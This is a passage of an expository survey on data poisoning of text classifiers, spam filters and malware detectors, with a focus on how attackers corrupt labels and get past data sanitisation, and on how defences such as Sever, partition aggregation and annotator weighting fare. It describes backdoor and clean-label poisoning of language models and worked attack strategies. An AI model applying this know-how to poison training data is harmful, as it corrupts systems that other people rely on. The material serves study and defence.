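Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in their image data. When the defender had to estimate the centres and 30% of the data was poisoned, their attack raised the error on handwritten digits from 1% to 40%. If the defender had known the true centres, the error could not have exceeded 7%. On photographs of dogs and fish, the error rose from 1% to 22%. At poisoning rates up to 5%, they could certify that both datasets were resilient. An attacker who can supply only a few percent of the data can therefore barely change the filter that his examples have to pass.

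### Attacks built to pass the rules

Koh and colleagues developed three attacks for this situation and tested them on IMDB and on a set of spam and legitimate emails from the Enron corpus, which had 4,137 training emails and a vocabulary of about 5,100 words. The attacker added at most 3% poisoned examples, and the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data. The defender applied only one of the five rules at a time, but each attack had to succeed whichever one was used.

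The attacks get past the nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss rules mainly by concentrating the poisoned examples in a few tight groups. Examples in a group have close neighbours, and together they can shift the main directions that the SVD rule calculates. The model is also more likely to fit a group than a single outlier, because fitting one member means fitting them all, and this keeps their training loss low.

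Koh and colleagues prove that, against an SVM or logistic regression, copies of just two distinct poisoned examples, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set could produce. With the hinge loss, for instance, ten positive examples that the model fits poorly push the weights in the direction of their sum, and ten copies of their average have the same effect. The proof assumes that the set of permitted examples is fixed and convex, so the average of any permitted examples is also permitted. It also allows fractional numbers of copies.

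The attacker can pass the distance and slab rules by searching only among examples that satisfy them. He can calculate both rules from the clean data beforehand, because 3% poisoning hardly moves the centres.

The **influence attack** uses gradient ascent to solve the two-level problem described earlier. It moves only two examples, one per class, and after each step it returns them to the nearest points that the distance and slab rules allow.

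In the **KKT attack**, a model-targeted method, the attacker first chooses a decoy, which is a bad model for the victim to learn. To make the decoy, the attacker takes test examples that the clean model already fits poorly, flips their labels, adds several copies of them to the clean training data and trains a model on the result. When training ends, the gradients from all the examples and the weight penalty sum to zero (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, condition). The attacker therefore calculates the gradient of the clean data at the decoy and looks for two poisoned examples that cancel it.

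The **min-max attack** uses the online algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues, but also requires every poisoned example to have a low loss under a decoy. Without this requirement, the algorithm chooses examples that the victim's model never fits, so the loss rule removes them and the error on Enron reaches only 10%.

The table shows the test error at 3% poisoning under whichever rule worked best for the defender.

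| Attack | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 12% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The IMDB figure of 29% is higher than the 23% that Steinhardt and colleagues reached, but their defender knew the true centres and set each limit to exclude the outermost 30% of the clean data rather than 5%.

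The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. To see how much knowing the training method matters, Koh and colleagues kept the same attacks but changed how the defender trained. In one test the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, and in another the defender made only one pass over the data. The attacks remained effective against four of the rules, but the loss rule reduced the damage significantly. An attacker who guesses the model wrongly can't be sure that the poisoned examples will have a low loss.

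A person might also notice the poisoned examples. Koh and colleagues assume that the dataset is too large for anyone to read, and they note that a list of word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. The attacker also chooses the labels, which an expert might consider wrong. The results therefore apply most directly to a company that takes labels from star ratings and cleans its data automatically. If annotators read and label every review, the attacker would also have to turn the word counts into a plausible review that matches its label.

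### Getting back to whole word counts

The search for poisoned examples produces fractional word counts, which the attacker has to round. Koh and colleagues round at random, so a count of 2.4 becomes 3 with 40% probability and 2 otherwise, which keeps the average over many examples at 2.4.

Rounding word counts to whole numbers can push an example past the distance limit. For example, counts of 0.01 for each of 1,000 words contribute 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 to the squared length of the feature vector. Rounding changes about ten of these counts to 1 and the rest to 0, which raises the contribution to about 10. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this by keeping their examples well inside the limit, which left the attacker fewer options.

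Koh and colleagues instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. The expected square of a rounded count changes linearly between neighbouring whole numbers, so at 0.5, for example, it is halfway between 0² and 1². This lets them write the limit as a set of linear constraints, which standard solvers can handle. The solutions also tend to be nearly whole numbers, so rounding changes them less.

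Random rounding also scatters examples that the attacker wanted to keep together. Koh and colleagues compensate by making fewer rounded examples and including each one two or three times. In the influence attack on Enron, the linear constraints added a few percentage points to the error. An older version of the attack, without these constraints or the concentration of examples, never raised the error above 10%.

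### Why a stronger penalty can help the attacker

When Koh and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large weights against attacks that pass the distance rule, test error generally rose, even though the penalty limits how much any single example can change the model.

Suppose 2,000 honest positive reviews each use *great* once. An attacker adds 300 reviews labelled negative, each of which uses *great* ten times and an invented word once. With a weak penalty on large weights, the classifier can give *great* a weight of +1 and the invented word a weight of −11. These weights fit all the reviews, so the attack does not harm honest reviews containing *great*. A strong penalty prevents a weight as large as −11. The classifier can then fit the poisoned reviews only by lowering the weight of *great*, and the attacker's 3,000 uses of the word outweigh the 2,000 honest ones.

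A stronger penalty can help the defender by making poisoned examples harder to fit, so that the loss rule catches more of them. Weakening the penalty doesn't reliably stop the attacks. When Koh and colleagues reduced it to a tenth of its original strength, the error under the influence attack fell below 10%, but the min-max attack still caused an error of 22%.

Part of the problem is that the hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few examples can outweigh many. Koh and colleagues note that if training minimised the number of mistakes directly, an attacker with 3% of the data could add only about three percentage points to the error on the training set. But finding the model with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard, so training programs use substitutes such as the hinge loss.

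### Looking for examples that pull together

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) looks for poisoned examples by their effect on the model instead of their position. To change the model substantially, a small group of examples has to pull the weights hard and in a consistent direction. Sever trains a model and calculates each example's gradient, which measures this pull. It then subtracts the average gradient from each one, finds the direction in which the results vary most, and removes the examples whose gradients extend furthest along it. It repeats the process on the remaining data.

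If the gradients of the clean examples don't vary too widely, Sever's theoretical guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of features grows. This matters for text, where the distance rule becomes looser with every irrelevant word.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron data with many variants of an attack by Koh and colleagues. At 1% poisoning, the most damaging variant against Sever raised the error from 3% to 7.3%, while the highest errors for the other defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

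At 3% poisoning, Sever's worst error was 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks caused far more damage than the others because the model initially classified some of their poisoned examples correctly. These examples had no gradient, so Sever could not detect them until it had removed other poisoned examples and retrained. With three rounds of removal instead of two, the error under these six attacks was at most 7.4%.

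This is good evidence that Sever works against attacks designed to pass simpler rules. But choosing the worst of the existing variants is a weaker test than designing a new attack against Sever. Diakonikolas and colleagues also used the true poisoning rate, which a company wouldn't know, to decide how many examples to remove. They added the third round after seeing where two rounds failed.

### Giving the attack its own model

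A naive Bayes spam filter learns one set of word probabilities for spam and another for legitimate mail. If an attacker sends emails full of words typical of legitimate mail and the filter trains on them as spam, its spam probabilities move towards those of legitimate mail. Miller and colleagues reduce this effect by allowing spam to have two sets of word probabilities, one of which should fit the attack emails.

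The second set starts from the vocabulary of legitimate mail, or from new "spam" that the existing filter classifies as legitimate. An algorithm then alternates between estimating which set each email came from and recalculating the word probabilities. A statistical test checks whether the second set improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The filter discards the second set if its emails mostly look legitimate.

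Miller and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 training emails from the TREC 2005 corpus. When the attack arrived during retraining, their filter stayed around 90% accurate with up to 100,000 attack emails, while an ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly beyond 20,000. When the attack was in the data from the start, the two filters performed similarly against weak attacks, but theirs did much better against strong ones.

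These attacks were very large, since even 20,000 emails is more than the whole original training set. They also suited the defence, because the attack emails consisted of words drawn at random from the filter's model of legitimate mail, which is very close to what the second set is used to detect. Miller and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tried to make the emails resemble both legitimate mail and spam.

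### Letting separate classifiers vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) limits the attacker's influence without trying to find the poisoned examples. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of *k* groups based on the example's content. The company trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. An added example enters only one group, so it can change only one vote.

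Suppose 101 classifiers vote on a review, 75 for positive and 26 for negative. An attacker who adds 24 examples can change at most 24 votes, so positive still wins by at least 51 to 50. The company can therefore certify this prediction against any 24 additions, even by an attacker who knows the method.

The guarantee weakens each classifier because it requires training each one on only a small part of the data. A company with 10,000 reviews that wants to certify a prediction against 3% poisoning has to allow for 300 added examples. It needs at least 601 classifiers that all agree, each trained on about 17 reviews. A text classifier with thousands of words in its vocabulary would learn little from so few. The method suits larger datasets and smaller attacks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports certifying at least half of the test images in one dataset against more than 500 insertions or deletions.

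If the attacker can only flip labels, the texts are trustworthy, so each classifier can learn from all the texts but only from the labels in its own group. This gives much better guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general method by splitting the data into smaller groups and training each classifier on several of them, so that the classifiers' training sets overlap.

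A variant of partitioning has also worked on text. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) found it the most effective of several defences, but tested only backdoor attacks and warned that training *k* models might be too expensive for many users.

### Cleaning methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns targeted and backdoor attacks, often on images. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that a successful attack must leave a detectable statistical difference between the clean and poisoned data. Their proof covers attackers with unlimited computing power, but it applies to attacks that use triggers and guarantees only that detection is better than guessing. Their experiments used images.

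*SAGE* compares each training example with a small set that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned. On one image dataset it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples in every test of targeted attacks, while discarding less than 2% of the data. All seven attacks used to test it were existing targeted or backdoor methods, and none was designed to evade it. Inspection can be unreliable when an attack changes an example's features but not its label. In a study that *SAGE* cites, professional annotators missed over 86% of images poisoned this way.

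Two methods require the defender to know less, but neither is for text classification. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters pairs of images and captions, and does not need to be given the poisoning rate, as Sever was in its tests. It ranks the examples by several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to determine which to remove and how many. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) protects models that summarise text, with one defence for companies that have the training data and another for those that have only the finished model.

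Text anomaly detectors can miss an attack entirely. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones in a dataset for training a language model on mathematics. The attack aimed to extract private data, not to lower accuracy. Three text anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge all had limited success, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

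## Can an attacker get wrong labels into the data without access to them?

The attacks that Koh and colleagues designed to get past data sanitisation need control over the labels as well as the texts. An outsider usually can't edit the victim's stored labels, but he may be able to influence the people who supply them. Leaving aside labels produced by models, there are four main sources:

| Who labels the text | How | What an outsider can do |
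|---|---|---|
| The victim's staff | They read it and choose a class | Write texts that do harm under the correct label, or that staff are likely to misjudge |
| Its author | An emoticon, hashtag or star rating | Choose both the text and the label |
| Other users | Reports such as "spam" or "not spam" | Create or take over accounts and report any message, including his own |
| Paid annotators | Several people label each text and the company combines their answers | Sign up under several names or recruit other annotators |

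Staff labels leave the attacker the least room. The attack emails in the SpamBayes experiments, for example, entered training correctly labelled as spam.

### Labels that the author chooses

Labelling by hand is slow, so many sentiment datasets take their labels from marks that writers put in their own messages. In *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, Go, Bhayani and Huang (2009) labelled tweets containing ":)" as positive and tweets containing ":(" as negative, and left out tweets with both. Other researchers have used hashtags, treating *#epicfail* as negative and *#thingsilike* as positive. Star ratings serve the same purpose for reviews.

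The pipeline then usually deletes the mark from the text. Because the mark determines the label, a classifier trained with the mark left in would rely on it, learn little from the words, and do badly on messages without a mark.

Suppose an attacker posts "Still waiting for my refund :)". The pipeline labels the tweet positive because of the emoticon, deletes the emoticon, and trains the classifier on a complaint labelled as praise. The attacker has introduced a wrong label without touching the database. If *refund* occurs in 200 genuine tweets, 20 of them labelled positive, and the attacker adds 300 tweets like this one, the share of *refund* tweets labelled positive rises from 10% to 64%.

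Deleting the emoticon also makes the false label more harmful. If the emoticon had stayed in the text, the classifier could have learned to associate the positive label with it and changed the weight of *refund* very little. Anyone who later inspects the cleaned data also won't see the emoticon that explains the label.

Emoticon labels are unreliable even without an attack. In a study with live users, Boia, Faltings and colleagues found that an emoticon's sentiment substantially agreed with that of the whole tweet, but agreed with the accompanying text only slightly more often than chance. The earlier experiments on label flipping showed that random errors like these do much less damage than errors an attacker chooses. But they make an attack harder to spot, because someone who checks a sample of the data will find many genuine tweets whose words don't match their labels.

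Someone who labels their own text has as much control over the label as the attacker in Koh and colleagues' experiments, but also has to write readable text. Newell and colleagues' Twitter attacks succeeded against a pipeline that included a labelling step.

An attacker can feasibly get enough false ratings posted. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by Google's anti-abuse research lead, describes how users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. They wanted to lower the app's ranking, not corrupt a classifier, but adding 3,000 falsely rated reviews to 100,000 honest ones would poison about 3% of the collection.

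### Reports from other users

Email providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and use these reports to improve their filters. A spammer who controls some email accounts can send messages to them and report those messages as "not spam", thereby choosing both the text and its label.

Spammers have done this on a large scale. Microsoft sued an alleged spammer in 2010 for gaming Hotmail's filter with "not spam" reports from phony accounts, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of reports at a large webmail provider, where spammers used bots to vote from hijacked accounts. Its new clustering method detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The false votes also let the spammers' IP addresses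 keep sending longer, so the damage wasn't limited to classifiers that read the text.

Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein doesn't say how much these attempts changed the filter. Attackers also report a competitor's legitimate content to get it treated as abusive.

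Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply. Suppose 200,000 honest users submit five reports each, and an attacker submits 300 from each of 1,000 accounts. The attacker supplies 23% of the reports. A limit of ten reports per account reduces the attacker's share to 1%. But an attacker with 100,000 accounts could supply half of the reports under the same limit, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain.

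His other two measures apply wherever the labels come from. A provider can run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large changes. It can also refuse to launch a classifier that fails on a curated set of attacks and normal messages.

### A majority of five annotators

A company that pays for labels often has several people label each text and takes the majority answer. Suppose five annotators label each text, honest ones never make mistakes, and each annotator is malicious with probability *p*, independently of the others. Malicious annotators always give the wrong answer, so the final label is wrong if at least three of the five are malicious. The probability of this is

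10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

When *p* is 0.1, the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, so about 0.9% of the labels are wrong. The next table gives the results for other values of *p* and other numbers of annotators.

| Chance that an annotator is malicious | One annotator | Three | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
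| 0.3 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

With five annotators per text, raising the share of malicious annotators from 10% to 30% makes wrong labels about 19 times as common. Honest mistakes also help the attacker. If 10% of annotators are malicious and the honest ones err 10% of the time, each answer has a 19% chance of being wrong, and the majority is wrong for 5.1% of texts.

These figures assume that malicious annotators can't choose their texts. Suppose a company collects 5,000 answers on 1,000 texts, and malicious annotators give 500 of them. If those 500 answers were spread at random, they would make about nine labels wrong. If the annotators work together and put three answers on each text they attack, they can make 166 labels wrong.

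### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority voting treats every annotator equally. The Dawid–Skene model, a widely used alternative from 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives reliable ones more influence. It alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates of reliability to calculate the probability that each text is positive.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator labels positive texts as positive and negative texts as negative.

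If an annotator is right with probability *a* on both classes, each of their answers has a weight of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). This is 2.2 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60% and zero at 50%. If two annotators who are right 90% of the time call a text positive and three who are right 60% of the time call it negative, the weights add up to 4.4 for positive and 1.2 for negative, so the model labels the text positive even though most annotators called it negative.

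An annotator who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so his answers count as evidence for the opposite class. Always lying is therefore a poor strategy, as long as there are enough honest annotators for the model to detect the lies.

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) designs malicious annotators who answer honestly on most items and lie only where they can change the result. Suppose three honest annotators with 80% reliability split two to one in favour of the correct label. Each answer has a weight of 1.4, so the correct label leads by 1.4. A malicious annotator whose honest answers have earned him 90% reliability can outweigh that lead with a single lie. Because the model doesn't know the true labels, it measures reliability against its own final labels. A successful lie therefore also raises the liar's estimated reliability and lowers that of the two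 honest annotators who were right.

The attacker chooses the malicious annotators' answers to maximise the number of changed labels plus λ times those annotators' total estimated reliability. Like the optimised attacks on classifiers, this is a two-level problem. Miao and colleagues allow answers between 0 and 1, alternate between running the Dawid–Skene model and improving the answers by gradient ascent, then round each answer to 0 or 1.

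They tested the attack on real answers to three tasks. In the first, annotators judged whether smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight answers per photograph. When 27% of the annotators were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the final labels, while annotators who lied every time or answered at random changed few. Two malicious annotators giving 250 answers each changed over 10% of the labels.

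On 1,000 tweets about companies, with 20 answers per tweet, the same attack changed no more than about 2% of the sentiment labels. The large number of honest answers probably explains much of this, but it can't be the only factor, because the attack also changed a smaller share of labels in the third task, matching product descriptions, than it did for the photographs, even though each pair of descriptions had only three answers. An attacker also benefits when honest people disagree, as they are likely to do about smiles.

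### Attackers who choose which texts to label

In those experiments the malicious annotators received their items at random and knew how the company combined answers. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who can choose which items to label but don't know how the company combines answers. They design the attack against a method they know, such as Dawid–Skene, and hope it also works against the real one.

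The experiments covered four text tasks and eight methods of combining annotators' labels. Five malicious annotators each labelled half of the items. The table gives the share of previously correct labels that became wrong, averaged over the eight methods and over attacks designed for two probabilistic methods, including Dawid–Skene.

| Task | Honest answers per item | Malicious share of annotators | Malicious share of answers | Correct labels made wrong |
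|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment towards a company | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Matching product descriptions | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

In the product task, five malicious annotators made up under 3% of the workforce but supplied almost half of the answers. Each gave over 4,000, compared with an average of about 140 for honest annotators. A limit on how many answers one person could give would have prevented most of this.

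Weighting annotators by reliability sometimes increased the damage. An attack designed for Dawid–Skene made 14% of the correct sentiment labels wrong when the company used that model, but only 9% when it used a simple majority. For products, the figures were 93% and 47%. By appearing reliable, the malicious annotators gain extra weight under Dawid–Skene, whereas a majority vote counts everyone equally.

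Many companies also check annotators with test questions that have known answers. In a simulated test of ten such questions, the malicious annotators scored 87% on sentiment and 91% on products, while honest annotators scored 80% and 79%. On the other two tasks, the malicious annotators scored about ten percentage points lower than honest ones. The malicious annotators lie on contested items, and a test of randomly chosen items contains few of those.

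The strongest results depend on the attacker seeing the other annotators' answers. Tahmasebian and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, treat an attacker who knows these answers and the method for combining them as the worst case. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker see the honest answers for only 30% of the items, the attack made fewer than 2% of the correct labels wrong in each task. The malicious annotators also labelled fewer items in that test, so the missing information explains only part of the difference. A company can make this information harder to get by hiding annotators' answers from each other.

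*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studies attacks and defences for other ways of combining answers. It reports two defences that substantially reduced the errors caused by optimised attacks in tests on one synthetic and two real datasets.

### Telling the model who gave each label

Another approach is to keep every annotator's answer and train a model to predict how a particular person would label a text. Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, tested whether this limits the damage from malicious annotators. They used GoEmotions, 58,011 Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled with the emotions they saw, and grouped its 28 categories into positive, negative, neutral and ambiguous.

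Their simulated attackers marked comments as negative if they contained any of 15 common words, such as *government*, *religion* or *guy*. Three versions of a small language model learned from the resulting data:

- The baseline received only the text.
- User-ID also received a marker identifying the annotator.
- HuBi-Medium learned a set of numbers describing each annotator, and an adjustment for each word.

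If only some annotators mark *government* as negative, User-ID and HuBi-Medium can attribute this to those people instead of to the word. Ferdinan and Kocoń then used R² to measure how well each model predicted the answers of honest annotators. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

In the first experiment, every comment contained one of the chosen words and half of the annotators were malicious. Each malicious annotator changed an answer with a probability between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, roughly a quarter of all answers were changed, and the baseline's R² fell from 0.249 to 0.136, while User-ID's fell only from 0.282 to 0.267.

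The second experiment gave less support to the idea. Only half of the comments contained a chosen word, but malicious annotators always changed their answers to those comments. The share of malicious annotators rose from 0 to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. The models did not differ significantly up to 30%. At 40%, both personalised models did significantly better than the baseline, but at 50% only HuBi-Medium did. Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest that each comment had too few annotators for User-ID to learn enough about them.

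Personalisation therefore helped most when attackers were so numerous that a company would have a serious problem anyway. The attack was also simple, because malicious annotators followed one fixed rule and didn't disguise themselves. The experiment measured how well the model predicted the answers of annotators known to be honest, but a company classifying a new review has to choose whose opinion to predict without knowing which annotators are honest.

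### What correct labels cost the attacker

If none of these routes is open, the attacker has to use correctly labelled texts. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna measured how much more poisoned data a backdoor needs in this case.

With label flipping, the attacker adds the trigger to a negative text and labels it positive. Fewer than 300 such examples made the trigger work every time on all three datasets. One of these, SST-2, has 60,614 training examples drawn from film-review sentences, so the attacker changed under 0.5% of the data. A plain clean-label attack adds the trigger to texts that are already positive, and on SST-2 it needed almost 3,000 examples, or about 5%. Gupta and Krishna report that clean-label attacks typically need eight to ten times as many examples as label flipping.

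The difference arises because the model can predict a positive text's label from the text's own words, without relying much on the trigger. In a negative text labelled positive, only the trigger fits the label.

The improved attack combines a correct label with a text that misleads the model. The attacker trains a classifier and uses an existing tool to replace words in a positive text until that classifier labels it negative, although a person would still label it positive. He then adds the trigger. An honest annotator labels the text correctly, but for the victim's model it is much like an example with a flipped label. This attack needed as few as 20% of the examples that the plain clean-label attack needed. The attacker's classifier was a different language model from the victim's, so he didn't need a copy of the victim's model.

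These figures are for backdoors and don't directly apply to availability attacks. Label flipping and the reworded attack left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but the plain clean-label attack on a spam dataset lowered it from 99.4% to 52.5%. That attack needed more than 10,000 legitimate emails containing the trigger, and Gupta and Krishna attribute the drop to the imbalance between the classes. An attacker trying to plant a backdoor can therefore ruin a filter by accident if he adds a great many correctly labelled texts to one class.

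Needing correct labels may hinder some availability attacks much less. The earlier one-feature classifier, with 100 examples at −1 and 100 at +1, illustrates this roughly. Suppose cleaning rejects anything outside the range from −3 to 3, and honest annotators label everything above zero positive. Six examples at −3 with false positive labels move the boundary to −0.11. Six examples at 3 with correct positive labels make the positive class more extreme and move the boundary to 0.06. The attacker therefore needs about twice as many correctly labelled examples to move the boundary the same distance, and for this classifier the ratio never exceeds about three, whatever the permitted range.

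The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also needs few messages. A support vector machine is harder to poison this way, because exaggerated praise with a positive label would usually lie beyond its margin and have no effect. To poison one with correct labels, the attacker needs texts that people label correctly but the model misclassifies or gets right only by a small margin.

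## Are labels produced by software or language models safer?

Many companies use software to label most of their texts because annotators are slow and expensive. For those texts, an attacker can't bribe annotators or sign up as several of them. But the software often bases its labels on a few surface cues, which the author of a text can choose.

Companies use software to help label text in four main ways. In weak supervision, handwritten rules assign the labels. In self-training, a model trains on its own predictions. In active learning, a model selects which texts people should label. A company can also use a general language model in place of human annotators.

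### Labels from keyword rules

A labelling function is a rule that takes a text and either returns a label or abstains. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes a common type that assigns a class to every text containing a chosen keyword. *Cheap Learning* (2024) explains that the rules overlap and make mistakes, so a probabilistic model combines their labels. *Snorkel* (2017), a system for writing such rules, also accepts crowdsourced labels, so malicious annotators can still have some influence.

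Suppose the review company labels reviews containing *great* as positive and reviews containing *refund* as negative. The complaint "Great, a third week without my money back" matches only the first rule, so it is added to the training data as a positive review. Honest customers write sarcastic reviews too, but an attacker can write hundreds of them, and the rule will mislabel every one. If five annotators voted on each label instead, the attacker would have to mislead at least three of them every time.

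What triggered a rule may be missing from the classifier's input, as with deleted emoticons. One rule in *Cheap Learning* for finding personal attacks in online comments returns "attack" whenever a comment exceeds a certain length. If no other rule applied, a long, polite comment would get that label. A classifier trained on length-normalised word counts has no direct measure of length, so it would link the label to the polite words. Both examples are inferences from how the rules work, and the closest measured attack concerns malware.

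### Label spoofing in Android malware

Many training sets for malware detectors take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with dozens of antivirus programs. If enough programs flag a file, the people building the dataset label it malicious. Antivirus programs often search for signatures, which are byte patterns or fingerprints of files already known to be malicious.

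*Trust Under Siege* added one small file with a known signature to harmless Android apps. The apps remained harmless, and their size typically grew by 1.4%. The file went into a folder that the study's three feature extractors ignore, so the extracted features did not change. VirusTotal flagged all 160 altered apps uploaded to it, with an average of 13 out of 62 antivirus programs flagging each one. As a control, the study unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding the file, and no program flagged any of them.

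They then simulated the effect on detectors trained on about 33,000 apps. The table shows the share of malware that three detectors caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.

| Share of training apps with a spoofed label | Linear SVM | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 74.6% | 94.1% | 56.6% |
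| 20% | 57.3% | 91.3% | 46.7% |

At 1% the damage is small by this measure. It is larger under a stricter limit of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless apps, where the neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%. Under the same strict limit and with 10% of labels spoofed, a defence that compares each app's label with those of its nearest neighbours raised the neural network's detection rate by about 20 percentage points but lowered that of the boosted trees by about as much.

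The attack depends on knowing which folder the features leave out. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by changing only the few bytes that decide an antivirus program's verdict. These changes barely affect most feature sets, and they can make malware look harmless or harmless programs look malicious. In a test with 13 antivirus programs and eight detectors, the detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the chosen targets, although the poisoned files for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. The detectors' overall performance hardly changed. On VirusTotal itself, the attack pushed harmless programs past the usual thresholds for "malicious", but for malware the paper showed only a substantial drop in detections.

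A text pipeline has the same weakness if its labelling rules depend on hashtags, links or capital letters that cleaning later removes. The percentages don't apply to text, though, because a review has no equivalent of an unread folder, and a keyword that triggers a rule normally remains in the text the classifier receives. VirusTotal also shows its verdict to anyone who submits a file, so an attacker can keep trying until the label changes, whereas someone who posts a review never sees its label.

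### Training on guessed labels

In semi-supervised learning, a model is trained on a few labelled texts and many unlabelled ones. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled texts, and training treats the confident predictions as real labels. An attacker can therefore introduce a false label without supplying it himself, by leading the model to predict it.

Suppose the only labelled reviews are "Great music" (positive) and "Awful, slow" (negative). The smallest weights that fit them are +½ each for *great* and *music* and −½ each for *awful* and *slow*. An attacker posts two unlabelled reviews, "Great refund" and "Refund, waiting".

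1. "Great refund" scores +½, so the model guesses positive. "Refund, waiting" scores 0 and gets no label yet.
2. Retraining with the guessed label gives *refund* a weight of +⅓, so "Refund, waiting" now scores +⅓ and also becomes positive.
3. After another round, *waiting* has a weight of +½.

If *still* is a stop word, the complaint "Still waiting" now counts as praise. In a real collection, honest complaints would lower the weight of *waiting*, and many methods accept only high-confidence guesses, so the attacker would need more reviews and smaller steps between them.

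*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) introduced this attack on image classifiers. The attacker picks a target image and a labelled image of the class he wants the target assigned to, then uploads a series of blends that gradually change from the labelled image into the target. The model labels the first blend correctly, gives the next one the same label because it is so similar, and so on until it mislabels the target. In tests on three image datasets, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when the blends made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. Attackers who knew none of the labelled images succeeded about half the time when the blends made up 1%.

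The more accurate training methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled data. More labelled images often made the model harder to attack. The attacks did not reduce accuracy on other images, so these results concern targeted attacks and provide little evidence about availability attacks.

Attackers can use similar methods to plant backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) influenced the labels the model predicted for the poisoned examples and reached an average success rate of up to 96.9%. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) found that an earlier attack failed because the model never predicted the label the attacker needed, and concluded that poisoned examples should already belong to the attacker's chosen class.

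Nobody seems to have published a test that applies Carlini's attack to text. An attacker can't blend two reviews the way they can blend two images, but they could replace one word at a time, as in the example above. The closest result for text comes from the threat-intelligence feed described earlier, although analysts there also had to confirm the tweets that the network accepted.

### Taking over the annotators' time

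Active learning saves money by asking people to label only the texts about which the model is least certain. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives a text a probability *p* of being positive, its entropy is

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

The entropy is 0.33 when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. Suppose a company has 10,000 unlabelled reviews and can pay for 500 labels. An attacker adds 500 reviews that mix praise and complaint so evenly that the model can't classify them. These make up less than 5% of the pool, but if they have the highest entropy, the company spends its entire budget labelling them.

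Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, did this with images. They used a fixed, publicly available network to extract features and altered 500 images almost invisibly so that they all produced nearly the same features. The images still showed different things, so annotators correctly gave them different labels, but the classifier could not learn to tell them apart. Because it stayed uncertain about them, it used all 500 of its label requests on the altered images, although unaltered ones outnumbered them by about eight to one. Its accuracy was 34% instead of 86%. Retraining the feature extractor as well stopped the attack completely, but that takes many more labelled images than a company using active learning is likely to have.

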